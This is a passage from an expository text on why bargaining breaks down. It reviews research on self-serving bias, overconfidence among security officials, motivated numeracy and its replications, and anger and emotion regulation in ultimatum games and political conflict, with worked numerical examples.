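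The words "and so on" matter, as an example adapted from Aumann shows. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Ben learns only whether it is the 4. Both are asked how likely the card is to be the 1 or the 4. The card is in fact the 1. Ann knows that it is low and says 1/2. Ben knows that it isn't the 4 and says 1/3. Each can predict the other's answer, yet they disagree. But Ben doesn't know that Ann can predict his. For all he knows, the card is the 3, in which case Ann would think it might be the 4 and couldn't predict his answer.

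Once Ben has said 1/3, both know that the card isn't the 4. If Ann had been told that the card was high, she would now be certain that it was the 3, and her answer would drop to 0. Instead she repeats 1/2. Ben infers from this that the card is low and changes his own answer to 1/2.

People rarely meet these conditions. They may have different priors, in which case the theorem does not apply. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, but not everyone accepts this. People may also stop exchanging probabilities long before they agree. In a negotiation, each side has a reason to lie, so neither can take the other's stated confidence as a summary of its evidence.

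Aumann admitted that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly about probabilities. He suggested that each may suspect the other of the kind of systematic errors that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had recently described. Tversky told him privately that people may also disregard information that is unpleasant or does not fit what they already think. If Tversky was right, telling people more facts will not always lead them to agree.

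### How bias removes a settlement

In the earlier dispute over land worth 100, fighting cost each state 10. Suppose A's true chance of winning is 0.6, but A believes it is 0.75 and B believes it is 0.45. A expects 0.75 × 100 − 10 = 65 from fighting and will not accept less. B expects 0.55 × 100 − 10 = 45, so it will concede at most 55, which is less than A will accept, and there is no longer a settlement range.

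More generally, let V be the value of the prize. A deal is possible only if

(A's estimate of A's chance − B's estimate of A's chance) × V ≤ the two sides' total costs of fighting

Here the left side is 0.30 × 100 = 30 and the right side is 20.

According to the formula, errors prevent a settlement only when they push the two estimates apart, as happens when each side overrates itself. If both states thought A's chance was 0.75, both would be wrong, but they could still make a deal. Small disagreements don't prevent a deal if fighting is expensive compared with the value of the land. But if the land were worth 1,000 and fighting still cost each side 10, a disagreement of more than two percentage points would prevent one.

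### A lawsuit in the laboratory

Psychologists call the tendency to judge in one's own favour a self-serving bias. It affects ideas of fairness as well as predictions. In a 1979 study by Messick and Sentis, participants said how much a person should get for ten hours of work if another person had received $25 for seven. Those who imagined themselves as the ten-hour worker thought $35.24 was fair, on average, while those who imagined themselves as the seven-hour worker thought $30.29 was. Equal hourly pay would have been $35.71 and equal total pay $25, so a range of answers was defensible, and participants leaned towards the end that benefited them.

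Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested whether this bias causes costly conflict. They paired 98 business students from Chicago and Pennsylvania as the two sides in a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident. Both students read the same 27 pages of evidence and had 30 minutes to settle. If they failed, the defendant would pay whatever a judge had awarded after reading the same pages, which was $30,560. Every five minutes without a settlement cost each of them $5,000 in legal fees. The results counted towards their course grades.

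Before negotiating, the students guessed how much the judge would award, with a reward for accuracy. The plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by an average of $6,562 in pairs that later settled and $41,800 in pairs that did not. Both students in each pair had the same evidence about the accident, so hidden facts about the case cannot explain the difference.

The fees help to explain how such a gap could prevent a deal. At the start, a pair could save $50,000 or more by settling at once, which is more than $41,800, so by the formula most of them had room for an agreement. But they could not recover fees they had already paid, so the saving from a settlement shrank with each round and was at most $10,000 by the last. If each side began by waiting for the other to see sense, they could end up with no settlement that both would accept.

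This correlation does not prove that the bias caused the failures, so the researchers tested for causation by asking the negotiators in roughly half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating.

| | Control pairs | Pairs that listed weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |

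The students who listed weaknesses still disagreed about what the judge would decide, but the plaintiff was no longer systematically the more optimistic of the two. Babcock and colleagues attribute the extra settlements to this change. They acknowledge that the students may have taken the exercise as a hint about how to behave, in which case some may have compromised to please the experimenters. The sample was also small, with 26 control pairs and 23 pairs who did the exercise. Still, the exercise made students much more likely to settle without giving them new evidence, changing the payoffs or making them more intelligent.

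In an earlier experiment by the same group, telling students about the bias did not work. They expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

Some evidence comes from real disputes. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a field study that linked self-serving judgements to breakdowns in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. *Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane) compared each side's last position with the eventual result in 2,054 cases that went to arbitration or trial, and found frequent errors by both plaintiffs and defendants.

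The court cases are harder to interpret than the experiment. A plaintiff who refuses $50,000 and wins $20,000 may have been unlucky rather than biased. Only about 5% of disputes that enter the American courts reach a trial, and these are not typical. If lawyers made random errors, as often too gloomy as too hopeful, the cases that failed to settle would be those in which both lawyers happened to be too hopeful. The lawyers who ended up in court would then look overoptimistic even though lawyers in general were not. The experiment avoids this problem because it includes the pairs that settled.

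### Overconfidence among security officials

Wars depend on the judgement of people with more experience than business students. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, nearly all attending advanced courses at military colleges. They made 63,130 estimates of the chance that a statement was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

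Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they claimed to be certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They had useful knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit.

Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability someone gives and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. A person who says 90% about statements that are true 57% of the time scores

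0.57 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.43 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.354

The officials would have scored 0.25 if they had answered 50% to every question. Their average score was 0.280, which is worse, and 68% of them scored worse than 0.25. 96% would have improved their scores by being less certain about every answer.

Another of Friedman's findings is more directly relevant to conflict. He asked half of a group of officials how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions asked both ways, they added up to 110% on average, so the officials tended to overrate whichever possibility they were asked about.

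Suppose A's and B's generals each estimate their own side's chance of winning, and the two estimates also add up to 110%. The two sides' expected winnings would then exceed the land's value of 100 by 10. This is less than the 20 that fighting costs, so a deal would still be possible, but with half as much room for agreement. An additional self-serving bias could eliminate the remaining room. This is only an extrapolation, because the officials judged general questions, not their own side's chances.

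Friedman's survey also measured quick impressions, not the considered advice that officials give at work. In one analysis he cites, 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit turned out to be underconfident. But officials often decide under pressure, and Friedman argues that even senior members of George W. Bush's administration relied on intuition when they assumed Iraq would be easy to stabilise after an invasion.

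Friedman did not test the officials' intelligence, but they were about as overconfident as 775 people recruited online who took one of the same surveys, so careers in security had not corrected the bias. Some officials, chosen at random, first spent two minutes reading that earlier groups had been overconfident and would have done better with less certainty, and this helped more. Their average score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest. Lower scores are better, so this was an improvement, but answering 50% every time would still have scored better.

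A warning helped these officials but not the students in the lawsuit, possibly because an official can follow the advice mechanically, by moving every estimate towards 50%, whereas a litigant has to accept that their own case is weaker than it looks. The same mechanical adjustment can still make a deal possible. If A and B each moved halfway to 50%, A's estimate would fall from 0.75 to 0.625 and B's would rise from 0.45 to 0.475. A would then accept as little as 52.5 and B would concede up to 57.5, so they could settle without discovering which of them was wrong.

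### Myside bias and intelligence

Self-serving judgement in a dispute is closely related to myside bias. Several experiments suggest that more intelligent people are no less prone to this bias, at least when nobody warns them about it. If they were less prone to it, greater intelligence would make settlements easier.

In one study, Stanovich and West told a group of American students that a particular German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in another vehicle in a crash. 78.4% said the United States should ban it. Another group read that the Ford Explorer, an American car, was equally dangerous and that Germany was considering a ban. Only 51.4% of this group thought Germany should ban it. The difference was no smaller among students with above-average intelligence scores than among the others.

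This experiment does not rule out that the students differed in what they cared about rather than in how they judged the evidence. Someone who puts American lives first can consistently favour a ban in America and be less concerned about Germany. That preference is not an error, and greater intelligence would give them no reason to drop it.

Other experiments are less open to this objection. Paul Klaczynski and colleagues asked people to criticise flawed studies. Those with better verbal ability criticised all the studies more skilfully, but were just as inclined as others to be harsher on studies whose conclusions they disliked. In his earlier work on arguments, Perkins found that more intelligent people produced more arguments overall, but that intelligence had much less to do with how many they produced against their own side. Stanovich and West also looked at students' opinions on 15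 subjects, such as whether smokers played down the dangers of second-hand smoke, and found that the bias was no smaller in the more able half of the students on any of them.

Intelligence does help when people are told to set their beliefs aside. Researchers have tested this with arguments such as: all things that are smoked are good for the health, cigarettes are smoked, so cigarettes are good for the health. The conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises. When people are told to assume that the premises are true and judge only whether the conclusion follows, more intelligent people are better at ignoring what they know about cigarettes. Stanovich and West think that more intelligent people are better at setting a belief aside but no more likely to notice that they should. People in a quarrel rarely get the instruction to do so that courts give jurors.

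Most of these participants were university students, whose narrow range of ability could easily have hidden a modest benefit of intelligence. Comparisons like the one with the two cars also measure bias only roughly, because each person sees only one version and the bias shows up only in group averages. "Little relation" is a fair summary of these results, but they do not prove that there is none.

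### Does intelligence make bias worse?

A well-known experiment seemed to show that ability increases political bias. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) divided 1,111 Americans into four groups. Two of the groups saw the results of a fictional test of a skin cream and had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who did not.

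| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The cream seems to do harm. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, calculate that 74.8% of those who used it got better (223 out of 298), compared with 83.6% of those who did not (107 out of 128). Most people look at the large number in the top left corner of the table and conclude that the cream works, but the right comparison is between proportions, because far more people used the cream than did not.

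The other two groups saw the same numbers as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with cities in place of patients and crime in place of rashes. The researchers swapped the column headings between these groups, so the correct answer was that the ban was linked to less crime in one group and more crime in the other. They also measured numeracy, which is skill with numbers and a readiness to use it.

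With the skin cream, numerate people did much better, and 75% of those in roughly the top tenth were right. With the gun ban, only 57% of equally numerate people were right. Numeracy helped liberal Democrats a good deal when the figures showed that the ban reduced crime, but barely at all when they showed the opposite. The pattern was reversed for conservative Republicans. As a result, Democrats and Republicans with high numeracy disagreed more about what the table showed than those with low numeracy.

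Kahan and colleagues explain this as a way of protecting one's standing in a political group. If a Democrat who favours the ban first thinks the table shows that it increased crime, she dislikes that answer and looks again, and she finds the mistake if she is good with numbers. If she first thinks the table shows that the ban reduced crime, she is satisfied and stops, however able she is. She therefore uses her skill only when it can help her side. On this theory, better science education could make political conflicts about facts worse.

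### The replications

Since then, other researchers have usually reproduced the bias, but the claim that numerate people show more of it is in doubt.

Connor and colleagues listed four successful replications up to 2020, one of them by Kahan and Peters. Their own experiment, with 746 mostly British participants and an immigration policy in place of the gun ban, found the bias but no extra polarisation among the numerate. They had planned for 1,600 participants, and with the smaller sample they could have missed a modest effect. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) registered their plan before collecting the data, which prevents researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the results. Some later reviewers count that study as a failed replication, while others consider its results mixed.

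Kahan and Peters responded to the early failed replications by arguing that small samples of volunteers do not represent ordinary Americans. A 2017 guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, also raised doubts about whether one of the failed attempts was a convincing replication.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tried to answer the objection about samples in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 Americans from a panel designed to represent the whole population, and one of the original researchers agreed beforehand that the panel was suitable. Each participant saw a table with the original numbers on one of five subjects: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

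People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to give the correct answer when it suited their politics, but numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether the answer suited them or not. On gun control, the original subject, the bias was about 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and 2 points among the rest, although the difference was not statistically significant. Taxation was the only subject on which more numerate people showed more bias, as Kahan's theory predicts, and that difference was not significant either.

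Stagnaro and colleagues counted one independent team that had replicated the original finding, six that had failed to and three with mixed results. Their count omits two of the successes on Connor's list, so the record is somewhat less one-sided than their figures. But the new study is the best single test so far, because it was twice the size of the original and its sample addressed the main criticism of earlier failed replications.

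### Loyalty or prior belief?

Even the original result would not have proved that people were protecting their identities. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand pointed out that Democrats and Republicans differ in what they already believe about gun laws as well as in party loyalty. Numerate people may have relied more on those beliefs than on party loyalty.

Relying on a prior belief can be reasonable for someone who is unsure of their arithmetic. Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80% chance that a gun ban reduces crime. She glances at the table, thinks that it shows an increase, and knows that such glances are right 60% of the time. If she also assumes that the study found the truth, the probability that the table really shows an increase is

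(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.27

She should conclude that she has probably misread it. If her readings were right 90% of the time, the probability that she had read it correctly would be 0.69, and she should trust her reading. The calculation doesn't depend on which party she supports.

Stagnaro and colleagues therefore measured prior beliefs separately. People were 6 points more likely to be right when the correct answer matched what they already believed. But politics still had an effect of 8 points, so prior beliefs do not explain all of it. Numeracy did not change either effect.

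The bias also depends on the subject and on how hard the problem is. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic questions, and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans on any of them. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave people a table about whether Muslim prayer rooms affect support for extremism, and found that they were more often right when the answer suited their ideology. Explaining in writing how to do the calculation reduced this bias only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially.

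Gustafsson's result suggests that many people fall back on their opinions because the calculation is laborious, and accept an unwelcome answer once it is plain. Printing the percentages reduced the bias, but there is only weak direct evidence that ability also reduces it, even though able people find the calculation easier. This may be because even able people seldom bother to calculate when nothing depends on the answer.

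### Three claims about ability and bias

Writers often confuse the claims that ability reduces bias, leaves it unchanged or increases it. In these experiments, bias is the difference between how often people are right when the correct answer is welcome and how often they are right when it is unwelcome. The figures below are invented to show how the three claims differ.

| | Right when welcome | Right when unwelcome | Bias |
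| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less able people | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Abler people, if ability reduces bias | 70% | 67% | 3 points |
| Abler people, if it makes no difference | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Abler people, if it increases bias | 70% | 45% | 25 points |

More capable people are more accurate in every case, even the last, so evidence that they make fewer mistakes doesn't show that they are less biased. Some research on false news has this limitation. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* describes a study in which Pennycook and Rand found that people who think more analytically are better at telling true headlines from false ones, including false ones that favour their own party. The paper also cites a large study that agreed with them and another that found the opposite. Even the favourable findings mainly show that analytical people are more accurate.

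In *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) studied the bias itself by asking 504 people in the United Kingdom to rate news messages on political and other subjects. Across 4,963 ratings, people favoured messages that suited their views. The researchers also measured cognitive reflection, which bat-and-ball problems test, and inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response. Both probably had only small associations with bias. On political subjects, greater reflection was more likely to go with slightly less bias than with slightly more. The results for inhibitory control were inconclusive.

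The evidence suggests that ability makes little difference to this kind of bias. If ability does affect bias on political subjects, it now seems more likely to reduce it slightly than to increase it. The claim that clever people are especially good at deceiving themselves rests mostly on the original gun-control result and a few replications, and the best test contradicted it.

Greater ability can still affect conflict, because people's estimates also contain random error, which ability can reduce. The effect of reducing it depends on how large the bias is. In the example of A and B, the two sides can settle if their disagreement is worth no more than 20. Suppose bias alone creates a disagreement of 10, and random error adds or subtracts 15 with equal probability. Half the time the disagreement is 25 and they fight. If better analysts removed the random error, the disagreement would always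 be 10 and the two sides would always settle.

But suppose bias creates a disagreement of 30. The same random error reduces the disagreement to 15 half the time, which lets the two sides settle. If better analysts removed the random error but not the bias, the disagreement would always be 30 and the two sides would always fight. So greater ability prevents conflict when the bias is smaller than the cost of fighting, but could make conflict more likely when the bias is larger.

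### Open-mindedness and extreme opinions

The students who listed the weaknesses in their own case were doing what actively open-minded thinkers are supposed to do unprompted. The same method works on other biases. Babcock and colleagues cite experiments in which people became less overconfident after listing arguments against their predictions, and judged new evidence more fairly after being told to "consider the opposite". In most of this work, telling people to try harder or to watch out for a bias had little effect.

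People who describe themselves as open-minded may not consider evidence against their beliefs unless prompted. Stanovich and Toplak found that scores on questionnaires about open-minded thinking do not predict who avoids myside bias. Someone may sincerely agree that people should consider such evidence and still not think of doing so in the middle of a lawsuit. Requiring both sides of a dispute to write down the case against themselves is therefore probably more reliable than choosing negotiators who score well on a questionnaire.

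Open-minded people can still hold extreme political opinions. An opinion can be extreme because it is far from what most people think or because the person is nearly certain of it, and open-minded thinking limits only the certainty. A pacifist who rejects all war may have weighed the opposing arguments carefully and may admit to doubts. Moderate views are not always the result of open-minded thinking either, since a moderate may never have considered an alternative to what their neighbours believe. Some people are also far from the political centre because of their values, which a fair search for evidence need not change.

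The evidence about certainty is better. In Friedman's survey, the officials who were more certain tended to be less accurate. He also reviews research suggesting that group discussion can reduce bias when members have different views, but that people who already agree may talk each other into a more extreme position. This is a particular danger in disputes, since a union committee, a legal team or a war cabinet usually consists of people on the same side. If A's ministers each enter a meeting putting A's chance of winning at 0.7 and leave it at 0.75, while B's estimate of A's chance stays at 0.5, the gap between the two sides' estimates grows from 20 to 25 percentage points and the last possible deal disappears.

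## How emotion and emotional instability cause conflict

Anger, like bias, can make a war cabinet miss its last chance for a deal. After an enemy attack, ministers may overrate their chance of winning, ignore losses that will come later, or want the enemy to suffer even if that also hurts their own side.

An emotion such as anger is a state that lasts minutes or hours. Emotional instability is a lasting trait, which psychologists call neuroticism and usually measure with questionnaires. Emotion regulation is the skill of influencing which emotions one has, how strong they are and how one shows them. A calm person can lose their temper once, and someone with a bad temper may have learned to wait a day before answering a letter.

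### What anger does to a bargain

The four-part model of an agent has no separate part for emotion, so emotion has to act through the agent's beliefs, its values or the weight it gives to the future. The earlier land dispute shows how much each of these matters. The land was worth 100, fighting cost each side 10, and both sides would accept any share for A between 50 and 70.

Anger makes people feel certain and in control, and more inclined to rely on rules of thumb, according to research reviewed in *The Effects of Intrapersonal Anger and Its Regulation in Economic Bargaining* (Fabiansson and Denson, 2012). If anger led each state to overestimate its chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, no settlement would be acceptable to both.

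Anger may also make people give less weight to the future. Suppose both governments picture victory vividly but give the later costs of war only a fifth of their proper weight. Each then counts a cost of 10 as 2, and the settlement range shrinks from 20 to 4. If each side also overrates its chances by just over 2 points, the range disappears.

Finally, anger can temporarily change what people want. Let *a* be the amount of its own gain that A would give up to deprive B of 1. A will accept a share *s* of the land if

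s − a(100 − s) ≥ 50 − 30a

where 50 and 30 are what A and B expect from war. With *a* at 0 the lowest acceptable share is 50, and with *a* at 1 it is 60. But it never rises above 70, however spiteful A becomes. A settlement that gives A 70 leaves B with 30, which is all B would have after a war, and A is 20 better off. If B is spiteful too, to a degree *b*, the same algebra shows that a settlement exists unless *a* × *b* is greater than 1. So in this model a wish to see the enemy lose must be extreme on at least one side to rule out every deal, whereas fairly small errors about who would win can do it.

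(The result assumes that people care only about what each side ends up with. Some are outraged by the very idea of trading certain things away, which is a matter for the next section.)

### Are clever people calmer?

More intelligent people are only slightly more emotionally stable on average, so intelligence probably doesn't prevent many of these failures by making people calmer. Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022), in *Personality and Intelligence*, combined data on 162,636 people and found a correlation of −.09 between emotional instability and intelligence, after correcting for unreliable measurement. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, found −.08 in data on 403,087 people.

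These correlations are tiny. If both traits follow a bell curve, a correlation of −.09 means that 47% of people with above-average intelligence are more emotionally unstable than average, compared with 53% of everyone else. Even if the correlation were entirely due to intelligence making people calmer, 15 more IQ points would reduce emotional instability by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

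The parts of the trait that seem most relevant to quarrels are no more closely related to intelligence. Anglim and colleagues report a correlation of −.06 for angry hostility, and about −.09 and −.10 for volatility on two other questionnaires. Stanek and Ones report −.06 for volatility. They found a stronger correlation for depression, at −.18, but depressed people are not necessarily quarrelsome. Agreeableness, which might also be expected to matter in a dispute, had no correlation with intelligence in Anglim and colleagues' main analysis.

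The cause of the small link is uncertain. Anxious people may score below their true ability because tests frighten them, or people who find tests hard may become anxious about them. High ability may also make life less stressful. Anglim and colleagues note that most of the data come from confidential research in which participants had little to lose, so fear of the test is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

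In personality questionnaires, people report what they are usually like. A clever negotiator could have an ordinary temper and still be unusually good at controlling it, so correlations between their answers and intelligence don't show whether intelligence helps people control their emotions.

### Anger in the ultimatum game

Much of the experimental evidence comes from the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum such as $10. The other, the responder, can accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. Someone who wanted only money would accept any positive offer, but people typically reject offers below 20% of the total. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability and anger* reports that responders often reject anything under 40%, but do so much less when they think the proposer is a computer. The money is the same in either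 case, so responders must be reacting to more than the amount.

*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (2023) gives two explanations for why responders reject unfair offers. They may value fairness or want to punish greed, so rejecting the offer gets them what they want. Or anger may override what they want, including any concern for fairness. The paper favours the first explanation. If that is right, a rejection need not be an error, or even a costly conflict as defined earlier, because the responder may prefer that both players get nothing rather than take $2 while the other gets $8.

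We can't tell from a single rejection whether it reflects a lasting preference or a passing mood. Delaying the decision can help, because moods fade. In Grimm and Mengel (2011), *Let me sleep on it*, responders accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they had to decide at once, and 60–80% when they decided after about ten minutes. This suggests that many of the immediate rejections came from a passing emotion.

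A large internet experiment, *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, found that waiting does not always help. When players divided cash, responders rejected offers about as often after 24 hours as before. When they divided tickets in a lottery with several large prizes, responders rejected fewer unfair offers at first and fewer still after a day. The difference between cash and lottery tickets was greater among people with lower cognitive ability. Some people apparently have a settled wish to reject unfair offers, at least when doing so costs them little.

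Fabiansson and Denson tested the effect of anger more directly by provoking it. Each of 50 Australian students gave a short speech about topics such as their life goals to someone they believed was another student. Half then received a message calling the speech boring and a waste of time, and the others received neutral comments. Afterwards, they chose between two ways of sharing money:

- $6 for themselves and $6 for the partner
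- $5 for themselves, nothing for the partner and $5 for a stranger

Seventy-two percent of the insulted students gave up a dollar to leave their partner with nothing, compared with 36% of the others. In an ultimatum game, the insulted students also offered less to the person who had insulted them and tended to reject more of that person's offers, though that last difference fell just short of statistical significance. They were more generous to strangers than the students who had not been insulted were. Anger had therefore changed how they wanted to treat one person, rather than making them selfish or careless in general. The study had only 50 students, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

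It is less clear that calming people down makes them accept more offers. In van ’t Wout, Chang and Sanfey (2010), *The influence of emotion regulation on social interactive decision-making*, people who used reappraisal did accept unfair offers more often. Reappraisal means interpreting an event differently to change how you feel about it, as when an employee decides that a rude boss is having a bad day.

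Fabiansson and Denson did not find this. In a second experiment, they insulted all 87 students. They told half of them beforehand that their partner seemed to be in a bad mood, and later had them spend 20 minutes writing about the encounter as a neutral observer would. The others wrote about things like the layout of a supermarket. Both exercises reduced anger, but in the supermarket group it returned once bargaining began. The students who had reappraised the insult offered an average of $3.90 out of $10, compared with $3.41 in the other group, but they rejected about as many offers. This may be because they had not reappraised the low offers that came later.

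### Teaching people to reappraise a war

Ordinary citizens can affect real conflicts through the policies they support. *Integrative emotion regulation relates to sympathy and support for outgroups* summarises research linking anger, hatred and fear to less forgiveness and more support for military action, and hope and sympathy to support for conciliation. These links could arise because hawkish people are more easily angered by the enemy, so researchers have to change people's emotions to test whether emotion itself affects their views.

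In *Can Emotion Regulation Change Political Attitudes in Intractable Conflicts?* (2013), Halperin, Porat and colleagues tested whether regulating emotions changes people's political attitudes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Reappraisal Defuses Strong Emotional Responses to Israel-Palestine Conflict* describes their two experiments. In one, 39 Jewish Israelis looked at photographs chosen to make them angry. The researchers taught some of them to respond like scientists, in a cold and detached way, and gave the others no instructions. Everyone then watched a four-minute presentation on Israel's withdrawal from Gaza and what followed, including rocket attacks and the kidnapping of an Israeli soldier. The trained participants reported less anger towards Palestinians. They were also more supportive of conciliatory policies, such as letting food and medicine into Gaza, and less supportive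 of aggressive ones, such as bombing a building full of civilians to kill a terrorist.

The other experiment used a real event, the Palestinian president's request for full United Nations membership in September 2011. Six days before the request, the researchers questioned 60 Jewish Israelis, then trained half of them and sent that half three reminders by text message. The two halves had shown no difference in negative emotion before the training, but a week after it the trained group felt less negative emotion towards Palestinians and was again more conciliatory and less aggressive. The differences were still there five months later, when an experimenter the participants did not know gave them a short questionnaire.

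The samples were small. Trained participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear, although the unfamiliar experimenter makes this less likely for the later result. Halperin and colleagues attribute the change in attitudes at least partly to reduced anger. But they randomly assigned only the training, so it could also have worked in other ways, such as by making people think harder about consequences.

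An attempt to repeat the experiment in Colombia only partly succeeded. Hurtado-Parrado, Sierra-Puentes and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion Regulation and Attitudes Toward Conflict in Colombia*, tested 108 students in the week before the country's 2016 referendum on a peace accord with the FARC, a guerrilla army that had been fighting the government for five decades. The table shows the average results after a presentation on the FARC's violence.

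| | Trained | Untrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative emotion (10 to 50) | 19.8 | 23.5 |
| Support for conciliatory statements (1 to 6) | 4.88 | 4.56 |
| Support for aggressive statements (1 to 6) | 3.36 | 3.42 |

Training clearly reduced negative emotion but had no detectable effect on support for aggressive statements. The increase in support for conciliation was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for change in one direction. On the more common two-sided test, p would be about .09, above the usual limit of .05. The researchers also excluded 31 people with traumatic experiences, such as witnessing a murder, on the advice of an ethics committee. These people's anger might have been harder to change.

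More recent results are more favourable. *Emotion regulation and attitudes toward FARC-EP ex-combatants and Venezuelan migrants* (2025) reports two further Colombian experiments, in which training reduced support for aggressive statements and increased support for conciliatory ones. Trained participants also said they were more willing to donate money. The experiment on former guerrillas had only 53 participants, and its main tests were again one-sided.

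Small changes in attitude can matter when opinion is evenly divided. Colombians rejected the accord by 50.2% to 49.8%. Hurtado-Parrado and colleagues cite reports that opponents tried to provoke anger and fear during the campaign. Nobody can tell whether a calmer electorate would have approved the accord. Calm people can also be wrong. A detached voter might underestimate a real threat, and an employee who thinks their boss insulted them because of a bad day may have a boss who really does despise them.

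### Couples and leaders

These experiments changed how people felt briefly. Lasting temperament is harder to study because researchers can't assign it at random. They can instead compare people who have borderline personality disorder, which involves intense and unstable emotions, with people who don't. *Cooperative decision-making in borderline personality disorder* combined four studies of the ultimatum game and found that people with the disorder, or features of it, rejected offers about as often as other people. The difference was 0.05 standard deviations, but the margin of error included differences as large as 0.38.

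Emotional instability may do more damage between people who live together, since they have many more chances to provoke each other. Kelly and Conley (1987), in *Personality and Compatibility*, followed 300 couples from their engagements in the 1930s until 1980. Acquaintances had rated the couples' personalities at the start. The traits that best predicted divorce or an unhappy marriage were emotional instability in either spouse and poor impulse control in the husband. In *Conflict in Married Couples* (1991), David Buss found that newlyweds with emotionally unstable spouses had more complaints about how their spouses treated them.

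Kelly and Conley's ratings came before the marriages, so an unhappy marriage cannot have produced them. Some other difference between the couples, such as money trouble in the family, could still have contributed to both the trait and the divorce. Their 17 measures together explained only about a quarter of the variation in how the marriages turned out. Divorce is also an imperfect measure of harmful conflict, because some couples end their conflict by divorcing.

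The evidence about political leaders is weaker. Gallagher and Allen (2014), in *Presidential Personality*, used experts' ratings of American presidents and found that those rated higher on excitement seeking were more likely to use force. But psychologists usually count excitement seeking as part of extraversion, not emotional instability. There have also been few presidents, the experts knew which of them had gone to war, and a president's advisers and opponents also influence the decision to use force. Neither this study nor the studies of couples show that unstable leaders start more wars.

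### When a bad temper pays

Anger may also be useful in a dispute. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that being unable to act sensibly can be an advantage, because others cannot exploit someone who will not back down. Robert Frank, also an economist, developed this into a theory of emotion in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). He argued that anger and guilt help solve commitment problems by making people carry out threats and keep promises even when doing so no longer benefits them, and that others who expect this treat them better.

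The ultimatum game shows how it works. Suppose that a proposer with $10 can offer either $1 or $4. A calm responder accepts both, but a hot-tempered one rejects $1. If *h* is the proposer's probability that the responder is hot-tempered, the proposer can expect:

- from offering $1: 9(1 − h)
- from offering $4: 6

Offering $4 is better if *h* is above one third. A responder known to be hot-tempered therefore gets $4, while one known to be calm gets $1. The hot-tempered responder would lose money by rejecting $1, but the proposer never offers them $1. Being disposed to make a bad choice can serve a person's goals better than always making the best choice at the time.

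A tendency to anger can also prevent a fight. A rival might take land from a calm state a little at a time, but leave the land alone if any theft is sure to enrage the state that owns it.

The strategy backfires when others don't know about the temper. If only a fifth of responders are hot-tempered and the proposer can't tell which, *h* is 0.2. Offering $1 then earns the proposer $7.20 on average, so the proposer offers $1 to everyone. The calm responders get $1, while the hot-tempered ones reject it and leave both sides with nothing.

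If half of all responders are hot-tempered, the proposer offers everyone $4, and the calm ones benefit without having to carry out a threat. Responders can therefore benefit from looking angrier than they are. But if too many people pretend, proposers will stop believing them. Frank responds that real emotions produce signs that are hard to fake, such as a blush or certain facial movements.

Showing anger sometimes wins concessions. Fabiansson and Denson cite several studies in which people conceded more to angry opponents than to happy ones. In research described in *Shall I Show My Emotions?*, negotiators conceded more when their opponent was angry about the offer, which they took as a sign of the opponent's limits, but not when the anger was directed at them personally. Responders were also less likely to accept offers from proposers with angry faces. Showing anger can therefore make the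 other side angry as well as cautious.

The cost of mistakes matters too. Suppose that a known temper earns $4 instead of $1, but that there is a chance *e* of a misunderstanding that sets off a fight and costs the angry person $10. The temper is worth having only if

4(1 − e) − 10e > 1

which requires *e* to be below 3/14, or about 21%. The more destructive the fight, the smaller the risk of misunderstanding has to be. And two hot-tempered sides may make incompatible demands, like the agents who each refused less than $80 of the same $100.

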